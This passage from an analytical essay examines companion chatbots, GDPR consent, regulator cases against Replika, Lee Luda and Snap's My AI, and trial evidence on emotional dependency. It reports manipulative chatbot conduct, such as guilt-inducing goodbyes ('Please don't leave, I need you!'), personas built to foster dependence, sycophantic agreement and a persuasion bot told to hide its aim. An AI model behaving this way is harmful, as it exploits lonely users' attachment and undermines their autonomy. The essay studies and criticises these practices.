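| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

The study recorded people's stated preferences and did not track whom they actually turned to. Most participants in every group still wanted to talk to humans. But a month of short conversations with a general assistant, which had no instructions to act as a companion, changed what some people said they wanted.

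Uncertainty alone does not rule out informed consent. Surgeons can't say how an operation will turn out, so they tell patients the odds, and a companion app could do the same with figures like these. A harder problem is that the user's standards may change too. In January, Tomas would have called it a loss to prefer Nell's company to his colleagues', but by June he may see that preference as something he has discovered about himself. It isn't obvious which judgment should prevail, though Hearth earns more if the later one does.

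The requirement that consent be unambiguous is the easiest to meet, because a ticked box clearly shows that somebody agreed to something. It is poor evidence that they understood it, though. Solove cites a study in which making people click "I agree" beside the terms raised readership by only 1%.

### The cost of withdrawing

Article 7 of the GDPR protects users from a bad decision at sign-up by letting them withdraw consent, and it requires withdrawing to be as easy as consenting. A regulator can check this by counting the steps, and Hearth would do well because each takes one tap. But consenting and withdrawing have very different consequences for Tomas. He agreed to try an app in January, but if he withdraws consent in June, Nell can no longer respond to anything he writes about his health or sex life. If he also closes his account, he loses her altogether.

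Studies of users suggest this loss can be serious. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026) found emotional attachment in 4,432 posts by Character.AI users, about a fifth of those it examined. Some of these users described intense grief when a bot was deleted or became inaccessible. One wrote that a chatbot "got me through a really dark time". People who post about their chatbots are probably more attached than most, so this share is not a reliable estimate for ordinary users. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) compares such endings to what psychologists call ambiguous loss, where the lost person is neither fully present nor fully gone. It also cites research on users who felt anxious and guilty but carried on despite their distress.

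Grief at losing something valuable does not by itself make consent invalid. If it did, any companion chatbot that users would grieve to lose would be unlawful, and so would a choir that its members would grieve to leave. The recitals' phrase "without detriment" makes more sense as a limit on disadvantages that the company adds. The line between those disadvantages and the loss itself isn't always sharp, but some cases are fairly clear.

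In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), a study of users' difficulties in leaving AI companions, one participant's companion constantly asked her to reassure him of her love. According to the study, companions that express needs make users feel responsible for their wellbeing. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) tested similar messages, based on its earlier studies, in an experiment. When participants said goodbye, one version of the chatbot answered: "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" Such a message makes leaving harder without making the companion any better. It also doesn't change the account settings, so a regulator who tested the button for withdrawing consent would find nothing wrong.

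Designers could remove much of this pressure without removing the companion. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, recommends "ease of exit", meaning that conversations should end naturally, users should be able to delete memories or leave without guilt, and the chatbot should show no jealousy or distress when they do. These measures would do much more than a well-placed button to make withdrawing consent as easy as giving it, but Article 7 doesn't mention them.

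### When the relationship is what the user bought

Hearth needs consent for only some of its processing. It processes ordinary messages on the basis of its contract with Tomas, so he has no consent to withdraw for them. He can cancel the contract, but that would be as hard for him emotionally as withdrawing consent.

Under the Court of Justice's ruling in the Meta case, a contract justifies only indispensable processing, which is a real limit for most businesses. A shoe shop, for example, can't claim that it must analyse a customer's mood to deliver shoes. But a companion app sells attention to the customer's mood, so it can plausibly claim that it must analyse it, and it can probably make the same claim about remembering his brother's name. The contract for a more intimate service can therefore justify more intimate processing. However, a contract alone can't justify using health or sexual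 data.

Before the Court ruled, the law professor Martin Nettesheim defended a broad reading of the contract basis in Verfassungsblog's *Digital Autonomy in Contractual Relationships* (2022). In 2019 he had advised Meta on other questions in the same case. In his view, making a binding agreement about one's data is an exercise of autonomy, and a right to revoke consent at any moment is a poorer version of it. People might also get better terms from a company that can rely on their data.

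The Court took a stricter view of necessity. But Nettesheim also argued that data-protection law should not try to tell good contracts from bad ones, and that contract and consumer law should deal with unfair ones. This is close to the view of Boine, who wants those other areas of law to handle most companion harms. Under Nettesheim's approach, a data-protection authority could ask whether Hearth needed Tomas's messages to run Nell, but not whether it was fair to sell him Nell.

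The contract is also vague about what Tomas bought. It provides for a companion but doesn't specify how she will respond when he mentions a pub quiz, and Hearth can rewrite her instructions next week. By accepting the contract, he agreed only to a general description of the relationship.

### Doubts about consent in general

Lawyers doubted privacy consent well before companion chatbots. In 2013 Solove used the term "privacy self-management" for the policy of giving people control over their data so that they can weigh the costs and benefits. He objected that people can't do this weighing. By one estimate he cites in *Murky Consent*, the average person would need 76 days to read all the privacy disclosures they encounter in a year. People don't read complete notices, and shorter ones leave out what matters. He thinks the European approach of asking people to opt in is better than the American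 one of treating silence as agreement, but that both mostly produce fictional consent.

Solove doesn't want to abolish consent. Since it is usually doubtful, or "murky", he would let it give companies only a weak licence to use data, which regulators could challenge at any time. It would come with four duties:

- to obtain consent appropriately
- not to thwart people's reasonable expectations
- to be loyal to them
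- not to expose them to unreasonable risk

A duty of loyalty might rule out Nell's wistful replies. But Solove limits his argument to consent about personal data, so a court would have to decide whether the duty covers a manipulative persona that needs hardly any stored data.

Richards and Hartzog, in *The Pathologies of Digital Consent* (2019), sort defective consent into three kinds: unwitting, coerced and incapacitated. They say consent is most trustworthy when people rarely have to choose, can vividly imagine the possible harm, and have reason to take the choice seriously. Companion apps meet the first condition better than cookie banners do, since few people sign up for a new companion every day. They meet the other two poorly, because someone who downloads an app out of curiosity has little reason to think hard about it, and the risk that they may gradually stop seeing their friends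 is much harder to picture than a stolen credit card.

Some critics think the problem goes beyond the poor conditions for consent. *Consent as a Free Pass* (2019) argues that online consent can't morally transform the relationships it is supposed to reshape, and that relying on it burdens people with decisions they can't meaningfully make. In *Disconsents*, Levinson and Pozen (2026) see a wider pattern in which American law has come to rely more on consent while doubts about its moral force have grown.

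### The case for honouring the choice

Adults marry and join religious orders, although both choices change them and nobody fully understands either beforehand. A state that refused to recognise such decisions until they were perfectly informed would be treating its citizens as children. Nettesheim makes this complaint about data protection, arguing that second-guessing people's contracts infantilises them. The argument applies easily to companion chatbots. A man who knows that his companion is software and likes talking to it more than going to pubs may simply have unusual tastes. Even Solove accepts that autonomy requires some freedom for people to make choices that are not in their best interest.

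Experiments give this defence some support. In two of the studies in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, participants said whether they would rather tell a human stranger or an AI about a recent emotional experience. The researchers randomly assigned them one or the other for a five-minute text conversation. Among the 944 people in the final analysis, those who had wanted the AI and got it rated the conversation clearly better than people who talked to a human did. Those who had wanted a human but got the AI mostly gave it no higher ratings than people gave the human partners. Another language model judged the AI's replies about equally empathetic in both groups. People who had asked for the AI but got a human enjoyed the conversation less, so they seem to have known something about what suited them. People who had asked for a human did not rate the conversation lower when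 they got the AI, and were somewhat more satisfied with it.

The same experiments complicate the defence. Of the people who had talked to the AI, 70.1% said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. The shift also appeared among people who had originally asked for a human. The experiments measured this preference straight after a single conversation, so it may not last. If it does, a user's first choice of companion partly shapes the second.

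Critics reply that the law already overrides some informed choices. In *The Consent Fallacy* (2023), published by the Berlin internet research institute HIIG, Daniel Pothmann notes that people may not decide for themselves whether to wear a seat belt. He adds that addictive behaviour is involuntary even when people know the risks. That is a good reason not to treat continued use as proof of consent, but it justifies stopping adults from starting to use companion chatbots only if addiction is common among users or very harmful. Pothmann was writing about social media and offers no figures for companion chatbots.

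A more promising answer is to improve the choice. In *Defending Consent in Privacy Law*, Frischmann and Rajtmajer (2026) propose "demonstrably informed consent", under which a company would need reliable evidence that the person understood the important terms. They point out that firms already test comprehension in online ethics training. A companion app could ask new users what the character will do when they say goodnight, and admit them only once they answer correctly. Tomas would have learned much more from such a quiz than from Hearth's privacy notice, although he would have taken it before he had any feelings for Nell.

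The defence is strongest for the decision to have a companion at all. It is much weaker for particular tactics, because respecting Tomas's wish to talk to Nell does not require letting Hearth script her to make him feel guilty when they say goodbye. The difficult case is a user who asks for such tactics. Some apps let people set their companion's attachment style, and an adult who picks a jealous character from a menu has come fairly close to consenting to the influence itself. A company could reasonably honour the request, provided the user can switch the jealousy off without arguing with the character.

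### Do reminders help?

If consent at the start is not enough, one remedy is to keep informing the user. Several laws now require chatbots to disclose that they are AI, in some cases repeatedly. Legislators hope that people who remember they are talking to a machine will become less attached to it and less easily influenced.

Most users haven't forgotten, however. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports a July 2026 experiment in which 1,500 British adults chatted with a bot that argued for one of 60 policies. One group saw no label. Another saw a card saying "AI-generated" before the chat and a banner throughout it. For a third group, the card also quoted the bot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its aim.

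Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label and by 13.1 with the AI label, so any effect of the label was small. Nor did the label make people feel noticeably cooler towards the chatbot. The likely reason is that 98 to 99% of participants in every group, including the one without a label, knew they had been talking to an AI. The card with the instructions told people something they did not already know, and in the group that saw it, support rose by only 6.3 points.

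Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested warnings in a more personal setting. Their 2,610 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot instructed to take their side. A banner reading "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no detectable effect on any measure. Stronger banners, which warned that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong, slightly lowered trust and interest in using it again. But participants felt just as understood and cared for, and were no more willing to repair the conflict. Feeling understood is a large part of what draws people to companion chatbots, so these results give little reason to expect that a banner will weaken users' attachment.

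The public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the media scholar Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that reminding users they are talking to a chatbot might even do harm. Their February 2026 opinion paper is summarised in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. People often confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and so won't judge them or gossip. Reminding them of this could encourage them to confide more, and confiding deepens attachment. A lonely person may also feel lonelier on hearing that their only source of support is a machine. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo fear that, in the worst case, a user might come to think of suicide as a way to join the chatbot. They base their argument on earlier studies and did not test reminders themselves.

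Findings differ on how knowing that a chatbot is a machine affects trust and self-disclosure. Frei and Sparzynski (2025), in *Why Simple Bot Transparency Won't Protect Users From AI Companions*, cite research suggesting that this knowledge can increase both, particularly among socially anxious people. *The Transparency Trap* (2026), which surveyed reactions to disclaimers, reports that some respondents took an AI disclaimer as a sign of honesty, though this rests on a few comments. By contrast, Dolan (2025), in *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*, describes an experiment in which people revealed more when they believed the chatbot was a person. Because the experiment involved deception, it offers limited evidence about a Replika user who has known from the first day that the companion is software.

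Telling users what a chatbot is designed to do looks more promising than telling them what it is. Shi and colleagues propose warning users at sign-up that conversations may gradually reduce their wish to talk to humans, and alerting them when a chat turns from a task to emotional support. For Hearth, the equivalent of the British card would be a line such as "We have instructed this character to keep you talking when you want to leave." The company would have to write it honestly, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that such disclosures may have less effect as people get used to them. Their participants had also known the chatbot for only a few minutes, whereas Tomas would read the line after six months with Nell.

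## What did the Italian regulator's action against Replika address, and what did it leave out?

Luka, the company behind Replika, met few of the data duties that the invented company Hearth meets in full. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, stopped Luka from processing the data of anyone in Italy. The Garante was openly worried about the app's effect on people's moods as well as about their data, so the case is a good test of how a data-protection procedure handles such a worry.

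### The emergency order of February 2023

The Garante opened its case after journalists tested Replika and reported risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people. It then checked the sign-up process and found that Replika asked for a name, email address and gender, but not an age. Replika didn't block users who said they were minors, and some of its replies were clearly unsuitable for them. App store reviewers had also complained about sexual content.

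The age limits for Luka's app were inconsistent. The app stores rated it for people aged 17 and over. The terms of service banned children under 13 and required anyone under 18 to have a parent's permission, while the privacy policy mentioned only children under 13.

The Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* imposed a "temporary limitation" on processing the data of all users in Italy, with immediate effect. The Garante's president signed the order alone, under a rule for cases that cannot wait for the full board. Luka had 20 days to report what it had done in response, and ignoring the order would have been a criminal offence. A chatbot can't answer a message without processing it, so the limitation amounted to a ban, and Luka blocked access from Italy.

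Luka advertised Replika as a chatbot that could improve users' mood, calm their anxiety and help them look for love. In a passage of the order that is not mainly about children, the Garante wrote that these features could increase the risks to vulnerable people, because they can mostly be "traced back to actions on an individual's mood". A news report in Lincoln Daily News, *Italy bans U.S.-based AI chatbot Replika from using personal data*, quotes the same concern about people "in a state of emotional fragility". Critics of the compliance framing make a similar argument.

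The Garante's narrower legal objection was that Luka had not explained in its privacy policy how it used personal data, especially children's. Without that explanation, nobody could tell which lawful basis Luka relied on. It could not be a contract in the case of children, because minors in Italy cannot enter into one for a service like this. The Garante cited Articles 5, 6, 8, 9, 13 and 25 of the GDPR in its order, but did not connect any of them to the passage about mood or explain why it included Article 9, on sensitive data.

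### The conditions for reopening

Luka asked the Garante twice to lift the ban and attended a hearing on 31 May. In a letter of 14 June, it promised that users in Italy would no longer be able to have sexual conversations once the service returned. It planned a free version and a paid one with romantic content, and presented the paid version as a safeguard for children, arguing that asking for a payment card would serve as an extra age check. A critic might instead regard paid romance as a way of making money from lonely people.

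On 22 June 2023 the Garante suspended the ban on six conditions. Luka had to:

- show users in Italy an updated privacy policy before they registered
- put an age gate on every registration page
- add a cooling-off period, so that a minor who was refused could not simply enter another birth date
- give users an easy way to exercise their data rights
- submit a plan for keeping out under-18s, possibly with software that analyses their language
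- submit a plan for letting users flag inappropriate replies

Only the last condition deals directly with what the chatbot writes. It would help a user who receives an unwanted sexual remark, but would do little for someone like Tomas, the invented Hearth customer, who enjoyed the wistful replies that kept him at home and had no reason to flag them.

Luka reported on 14 July that it had met all six conditions. The ban had been suspended since June 2023, and in 2025 the Garante fined Luka and ordered it to correct the remaining defects. Some later accounts, including a commentary published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, say instead that the Garante "reaffirmed" its ban in 2025.

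### What the 2025 decision found

The Garante sent Luka formal charges on 27 February 2024. Luka neither replied nor asked for a hearing. The final decision, *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025*, concerns the service as it stood on 2 February 2023, though the Garante also checked what had improved since then.

| Infringement | Facts in February 2023 | Still wrong in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Lawfulness: Articles 5(1)(a) and 6 | The privacy policy referred vaguely to the service, to consent and to other legal authorisation, without linking them to particular uses of data. It gave no basis for using data to develop the language model. | Nothing that required a further order, because a new policy of February 2024 gave a basis for each use |
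| Transparency: Articles 5(1)(a), 12 and 13 | The policy was only in English. It did not distinguish chatting from model development, state that the service was for adults only, or give storage periods. It was misleading about data transfers to the United States and about automated decisions. | The policy was still only in English, gave no storage periods and could still mislead users about transfers |
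| Data minimisation and protection by design: Articles 5(1)(c), 24 and 25(1) | Luka did not check ages at registration or later, and did not block users who said they were minors. | Users could change their birth date after registering or get round the cooling-off period in a private browser window. The language check reacted only to explicit statements of age. |

The Garante came closest to addressing Replika's conversations in its finding about age. It was concerned that children would receive sexual or otherwise unsuitable replies. To fit this concern into data-protection law, it reasoned that Luka offered Replika only to adults and therefore had no need for children's data. By letting children use the service, Luka had collected more data than its purpose required and had failed to design the service to prevent this.

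That reasoning doesn't easily extend to adults. Luka needed to collect a lonely adult's messages to reply to them, so replies that were bad for that person did not by themselves make its data collection excessive.

The same reasoning led the Garante to drop its charge concerning the rules on minors' consent. Since Replika was not meant for minors, Luka did not have to identify a lawful basis for processing their data. This result is slightly odd, given that any child could join by entering a name, an email address and a gender, but it did not affect the finding about age checks.

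The Garante also did not decide whether Luka's lawful bases were valid. It found only that Luka had failed to identify them in time. In May 2023, Luka had said that its lawful basis was its contract with users for generating replies and legitimate interests for developing its model. It said it developed the model using small pieces of conversation, with identifying details removed, and users' reactions, such as "love" or "meaningless". The Garante reserved the right to examine these bases in a separate inquiry.

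Luka also argued that users share sensitive information with the chatbot spontaneously and thereby give explicit consent. This looks weak, because confiding in a companion is not an express statement about the use of data. The Garante never ruled on the argument, because Article 9, which covers sensitive data, was no longer among the charges by 2024.

Luka's data protection impact assessment (DPIA) played only a small part in the Garante's decision. The copy Luka submitted was undated and unsigned, so it could not prove that the company had chosen its lawful bases before February 2023. It also lacked the balancing test required to rely on legitimate interests. The Garante did not charge Luka under Article 35, which governs these assessments, or discuss whether Luka's assessment had considered emotional harm.

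The published decision leaves out the amount of the fine, which was €5 million according to the Garante's press release of 19 May 2025. Luka also had 30 days to correct the remaining defects. Also on 19 May, the Garante announced a new inquiry into the language model behind Replika. Its questions were again mainly about data. They covered Luka's risk assessments, the kinds of data it used, how it protected them during development and training, and whether it had anonymised them.

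### What became of the concern about mood

In its 2025 decision, the Garante repeated that the chatbot's replies were incompatible with the protection owed to children and "more generally, to all vulnerable individuals". It also mentioned the "highly sensitive nature" of the interactions and cases of self-harm that foreign media had linked to the chatbot. But it used all of this to support its finding on age checks. It found no infringement specific to vulnerable adults and didn't decide whether Replika's influence on mood was lawful.

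The Garante's treatment of fairness was similarly limited. Article 5(1)(a) requires processing to be lawful, fair and transparent, and the Garante formally found breaches of lawfulness and transparency. It mentioned fairness when it criticised the privacy policy as incomplete and inaccurate, but that criticism concerned what Luka told users about their data. The Garante did not consider whether the chatbot itself treated users fairly, though a broader reading of fairness might have allowed it to.

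If Luka had met all the Garante's demands on 1 February 2023, an adult Italian user would have found a privacy policy in Italian, a question about her date of birth, easier ways to exercise her data rights and a button for flagging replies. Her Replika companion could still have sent her unprompted messages, told her it missed her and offered her romance on the paid plan.

This supports the critics' view of the case, but it doesn't prove that the GDPR could not have been applied to these practices. Luka's failures were so basic that the Garante had little need to try an untested argument about manipulation. It could easily prove that an age check was missing, but to show that a persona had made an adult dependent, it would have needed conversation records and probably psychologists.

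In January 2025 three organisations, the Young People's Alliance, Encode and the Tech Justice Law Project, filed a 67-page complaint with the US Federal Trade Commission that directly addressed Replika's design. According to the IAPP commentary, they alleged that Luka had deliberately designed the app to foster emotional dependence and had used fabricated testimonials to attract users. The commission had not tested the campaigners' allegations when they were filed, but the complaint shows that lawyers could describe the same product as a consumer-protection problem without centring the case on data.

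### The court challenge

The Garante's decision is not final. In May 2026 its press release still carried a note that an appeal was pending, and no court appears to have ruled since.

A ruling on OpenAI may affect the outcome of the Replika case. On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma, Rome's court of first instance, annulled a €15 million fine that the Garante had imposed on OpenAI over ChatGPT. The court based its decision on the GDPR's "one-stop shop", under which a company with an establishment in the EU deals mainly with the data authority of that country, and did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the rules. OpenAI had no such establishment when it launched ChatGPT, but the Irish authority recognised its Irish subsidiary in February 2024. The court held that the Garante should have handed the case to Ireland by the time it issued the fine in November 2024.

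Luka had also claimed to have an establishment in the EU. In 2023 it told the Garante that it had a group of employees in the Netherlands, some of whom made decisions about data. The Garante rejected the claim because Luka gave no company name, address or registration document. To benefit from the reasoning in the OpenAI case, Luka would have to prove that it had a real Dutch establishment before the April 2025 decision.

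*Establish, Then Escape?* (2026), a commentary critical of the OpenAI ruling, argues that the Irish authority may have no power over conduct that ended before OpenAI had an establishment in Ireland, in which case no authority could punish it. If Luka won on similar grounds, the judgment would settle which authority was responsible, but not whether Replika had treated its users lawfully.

### The removal of erotic roleplay

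Within days of the February 2023 order, Luka removed erotic roleplay from Replika worldwide. Paying customers had been able to choose a romantic partner and exchange explicit messages with it. After the change, the companion deflected such messages or changed the subject. Many users wrote that their companion had turned cold or become somebody else. Moderators of Replika's main Reddit community posted links to suicide-prevention services.

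Luka partly reversed the change in March. It told the Garante in a letter on 31 March that users who had been active on 1 February could have sexual conversations, but new users could not.

In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), Julian De Freitas, Noah Castelo and colleagues treated the removal as a natural experiment, a sudden change that they had not arranged but could use for a before-and-after comparison. They examined what users posted on Reddit around the time of the update and ran experiments to test their explanation. De Freitas also worked on the experiment with guilt-inducing farewells in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*.

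Their explanation is that users felt their companion's identity had not continued through the update. Users who thought the update had replaced their companion with a different one were more likely to mourn, and they valued the new version less than the original. In further studies, users of AI companions reported feeling closer to the companion than to their best human friend, and they mourned its loss more than that of various other products.

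The study is good evidence that a software update can cause some users grief, though grief is not the same as dependency. It is weaker evidence of how many users grieved, because people who post on Reddit are not typical users. A before-and-after comparison also can't fully separate the effect of the update from that of the alarming news about the Italian ban, which appeared at the same time.

The Garante directly caused a loss for people in Italy, because its order led Luka to block the whole service there. The order took effect on receipt and made no arrangement for adults who were already attached to a companion. It is less certain whether the order also caused the grief of people elsewhere.

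The timing suggests that the order mattered. In its March letter to the Garante, Luka also listed the restriction on sexual conversations among the steps it had taken in response. But Luka was trying to get the ban lifted, so it had good reason to present its product decisions as cooperation.

The order did not require Luka to remove erotic roleplay, and it applied only to users in Italy, where Luka had already complied by blocking access. User complaints gave Luka another reason to remove the feature. In late 2022 users had begun to complain that even the free version made unwanted sexual comments, according to Silicon UK's *Italian Regulator Bans AI Chatbot Replika Over Data Concerns*. The order probably hastened the removal, but Luka chose to remove the feature worldwide, abruptly and, at first, without exceptions for existing users.

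The episode is awkward for both sides of the argument about data protection. The Garante had raised emotional fragility as a concern, yet neither its emergency order nor its final decision addresses how a companion could be restricted or withdrawn without hurting the people attached to it. Critics who want regulators to intervene directly in a chatbot's behaviour face a similar problem, because a sudden change in behaviour was what hurt these users. A rule against manipulative personas would therefore need to account for people who already love one.

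### Lee Luda

South Korea's data protection authority had dealt with a companion chatbot two years earlier. In December 2020, the Seoul start-up Scatter Lab launched Lee Luda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old university student, on Facebook Messenger. About 750,000 people talked to it in roughly three weeks. The company withdrew it in January 2021, after it had made hateful remarks about minorities and users had begun to suspect that some of its replies came from real people's private messages.

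Scatter Lab, the company behind the chatbot Luda, also ran apps that analysed couples' conversations. One of them, Science of Love, let users upload chats with a partner and receive an assessment of the relationship. The company used these conversations to build Luda. In April 2021 South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission found that the company had trained the chatbot on about 9.4 billion messages from some 600,000 users without removing names, telephone numbers or addresses. The company had also put about 100 million sentences written by women in their twenties into a database from which Luda selected its replies.

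The apps' privacy policies mentioned the development of new services. The commission held that this was not enough, because someone seeking relationship advice could not have expected their messages to be used as a chatbot's lines. It also found that Scatter Lab had collected data from children under 14 without parental consent, processed information about people's sex lives without the separate consent that Korean law requires, and kept the data of users who had left. It imposed penalties of 103.3 million won, then a little over $90,000, and ordered the company to correct its practices.

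Data-protection law suited this case much better than it suited the Italian regulator's concern about users' mood, because the wrong here was Scatter Lab's use of people's messages. Many of those people may never have spoken to Luda. The commission's findings did not address how the chatbot affected the people who talked to it. Scatter Lab launched a new version with the same persona in 2022, and nothing in the sanction prevented the company from offering a chatbot that played a friendly, always-available student.

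### My AI

The British case was mainly about the risk assessment, which the Garante had treated as a side issue. Snap gave its chatbot, My AI, to paying UK subscribers in February 2023 and to all UK users in April. In October the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection authority, issued a preliminary enforcement notice after provisionally finding that Snap had not adequately assessed the chatbot's data-protection risks before launch, particularly those to users aged 13 to 17. A final notice could have forced Snap to stop offering My AI in the UK until it had done an adequate assessment.

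Snap revised its DPIA. In May 2024 the office concluded that the new version complied with the law and closed the case without an enforcement notice or a fine. It said the investigation had led Snap to review the risks more thoroughly and show that it had taken suitable steps to reduce them.

Unlike the Korean sanction, this inquiry did not require that data had already been misused. By demanding a better risk assessment, a regulator can make a company consider harms in advance, and these could in principle include teenagers' reliance on a chatbot. But the office was judging whether Snap had properly assessed data-protection risks. It did not investigate whether teenagers were becoming attached to My AI, so its decision to close the case does not show that they weren't.

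### The limits of a data authority's mandate

All three authorities could reply that they can enforce only the statutes they have. Parliament gives a data protection authority power over the processing of personal data. If an authority fined a company because a chatbot's replies were too affectionate, without finding a breach of data-protection law, the courts would rightly annul the fine. The OpenAI ruling shows how strictly a court may treat even the question of which data authority is competent.

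Authorities can still achieve a good deal within these limits. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) points out that OpenAI introduced a privacy notice, a way to opt out of training and an age-verification system within weeks of the Garante's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023. A court later overturned the fine, but users already had the changes. On companion apps, age checks do more than protect data, because they can keep a child away from a sexual persona altogether.

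The reply is less convincing about what authorities choose to emphasise. The Garante itself raised the risk to people's moods in an official order, but it did not rule on that risk or, in the 2025 decision, refer it to another authority. Its later case against Character.AI suggests that its priorities have changed little. The news agency Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor reported that in July 2026 the Garante fined the company €158,000 for deficiencies in its privacy notice, a late DPIA and the late appointment of an EU representative, and that it also found problems with safeguards for minors and age checks.

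Authorities also cannot always divide the work neatly between them. In *Sezioni Unite della Cassazione* (2026), the lawyer Fulvio Sarzana describes a ruling on Telepass, an Italian company whose app offered car-insurance quotes. Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, had fined Telepass €2 million for not telling users that it shared their data with insurers. Italy's highest administrative court annulled the fine because the competition authority had not consulted the Garante, and in June 2026 the country's supreme court, the Court of Cassation, rejected the competition authority's appeal. The competition authority must now consult the Garante before it decides a case in which an unfair commercial practice involves personal data. It may go ahead alone only if the Garante raises no objection or does not answer within a reasonable time.

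A consumer case about a manipulative companion chatbot would probably fall under this rule, because the chatbot processes the user's messages. The Garante would then have a role in a case about persuasion, even if it never brought one itself.

The reply therefore defends the authorities better than it defends the idea that compliance is enough. An authority does nothing wrong by staying within its statute, but a company that has satisfied the authority can't claim on that basis that anyone has checked how its chatbot affects the adults who use it.

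| Case | What the authority examined | What it ordered or imposed | What it did not examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replika (Garante, 2023–2025) | Lawful bases, privacy policy, age checks, and unsuitable replies as a risk to minors | A temporary ban, six conditions for suspending it, a €5 million fine, and corrections to the policy and age checks | Whether the persona, unprompted messages or paid romance made adults dependent or manipulated them |
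| Lee Luda (Personal Information Protection Commission, 2021) | The use of private messages for training and replies, consent, children's data and deletion | Penalties of 103.3 million won and corrective measures | How the chatbot affected the people who talked to it |
| My AI (Information Commissioner's Office, 2023–2024) | Whether Snap had properly assessed data-protection risks, especially for teenagers | No final order or fine, after Snap revised its assessment | Whether users were becoming attached to the chatbot or relying on it |

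## Do companion chatbots make people dependent even when no data rule is broken?

The three data authorities did not measure dependency, but researchers have tried to measure it for other chatbots, in randomised trials and in surveys that follow the same people for up to a year. There is good evidence that a chatbot's manner can make people more attached to it. The evidence of dependency is much weaker, partly because few studies measured both whether people found it hard to cut down and what chatbot use replaced in their lives.

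### When does reliance become over-reliance?

Researchers have a fairly clear test for over-reliance on factual advice, which is whether people accept a system's answer when it is wrong. Emotional support has no wrong answers of this kind, and limiting its quantity would require somebody to decide how much support from an AI is too much. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines the kind of reliance rather than the amount.

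They define emotional reliance as how much someone turns to an AI for emotional support and help managing feelings. It becomes over-reliance when it grows more intense, compulsive or exclusive, or when it reduces the person's autonomy. Any one of these is enough, so over-reliance is somewhat broader than dependency. A woman who tells Replika about a bad day and then rings her sister is relying on it. If she no longer rings her sister because Replika is enough, or can't calm down without it, she is over-relying on it.

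Nguyen and colleagues also separate over-reliance from harm. Their taxonomy lists 14 conversational behaviours related to over-reliance and 35 kinds of harm, such as distress, loss of self-trust or damage to a relationship. An outcome counts as harm only if the conversation links it to the AI, so grief that a user merely describes to a chatbot doesn't count. Eom and colleagues similarly treat deepening dependency as a risk of harm, and distress at losing a companion as harm that has already happened.

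Nguyen and colleagues applied their taxonomy to 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika. They found at least one of the 14 behaviours in 63.2% of the conversations and harm in 12 (10.5%). One user, who treated her companion as a romantic partner, told it she felt guilty for not making more time for it, much as the invented Tomas apologised to Nell.

But the 63.2% figure overstates the problem. The most widespread behaviour was treating the chatbot as a genuine companion, and the most frequent was talking about one's private life. The researchers don't regard either as harmful in itself. Behaviours closer to dependency were rare. In five conversations, users indicated that they didn't need to talk to other people, and the researchers found a user returning compulsively in only one. Transcripts are also a poor way to detect dependency, because someone who has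 stopped seeing friends may never mention it to the chatbot.

### A month with a warmer chatbot

Researchers need to assign people different chatbot designs at random to find out whether a design causes attachment. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports two trials that did this with 3,534 British adults. In the main trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 people talked to an AI once and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

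The researchers used five versions of the language model Llama 3.1 70B that differed in how much they behaved as if they wanted a relationship with the user. The warmest version joked, expressed feelings, claimed to have personal experiences and showed interest in the user, while the coldest was formal and impersonal.

To create these versions, the researchers used a steering vector. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. From about 16,000 pairs of replies, one friendly and one reserved, the researchers trained an additional list, *v*, that pushes the model towards the friendly kind. They then added a multiple of *v* to the model's own numbers, *h*, at one of its layers:

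*h*′ = *h* + λ*v*

The model is warmest at λ = 1, coldest at λ = −1 and unchanged at λ = 0. This setting has an advantage over a written instruction because users can't easily undo it by asking the chatbot to behave differently.

The trial also randomised conversation topic and chatbot memory. Half of the participants discussed emotional and personal matters, and the other half debated British policy. Separately, half had a chatbot that kept summaries of earlier conversations, and the rest had one that started each conversation afresh. The trial could therefore test the effects of personality and personalisation separately, a distinction on which the argument about data protection depends.

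People who talked to either of the two warm versions became more attached than those who talked to either of the two cold ones. They scored 6.0 points higher out of 100 on separation distress, which the researchers measured by asking whether they felt sad that the week's conversations were over. They also scored 10.3 points higher on feeling understood and 5.8 points higher on intending to seek AI companionship in future. They scored 2.7 points higher on reliance, which covered wishing to discuss problems with the AI between sessions, and using its information or acting on its advice.

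Meanwhile, the warm versions became less enjoyable. Participants rated them 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Psychologists who study addiction distinguish between liking something and wanting it. Judging by each person's own trend, the researchers classed 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency, because over time they wanted the AI more while liking it less. They estimate that for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, one additional person would show this pattern. For warm versions combined with emotional topics, the estimate was one in 11.

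"Dependency" is a strong word for this pattern, since being sad that a pleasant routine is ending is attachment. The researchers measured wanting with only the single question about sadness, and scores rose most in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. Because the trial fixed the number of sessions, it couldn't show whether anyone would have struggled to cut down. The warm versions also didn't measurably change participants' loneliness or social connectedness.

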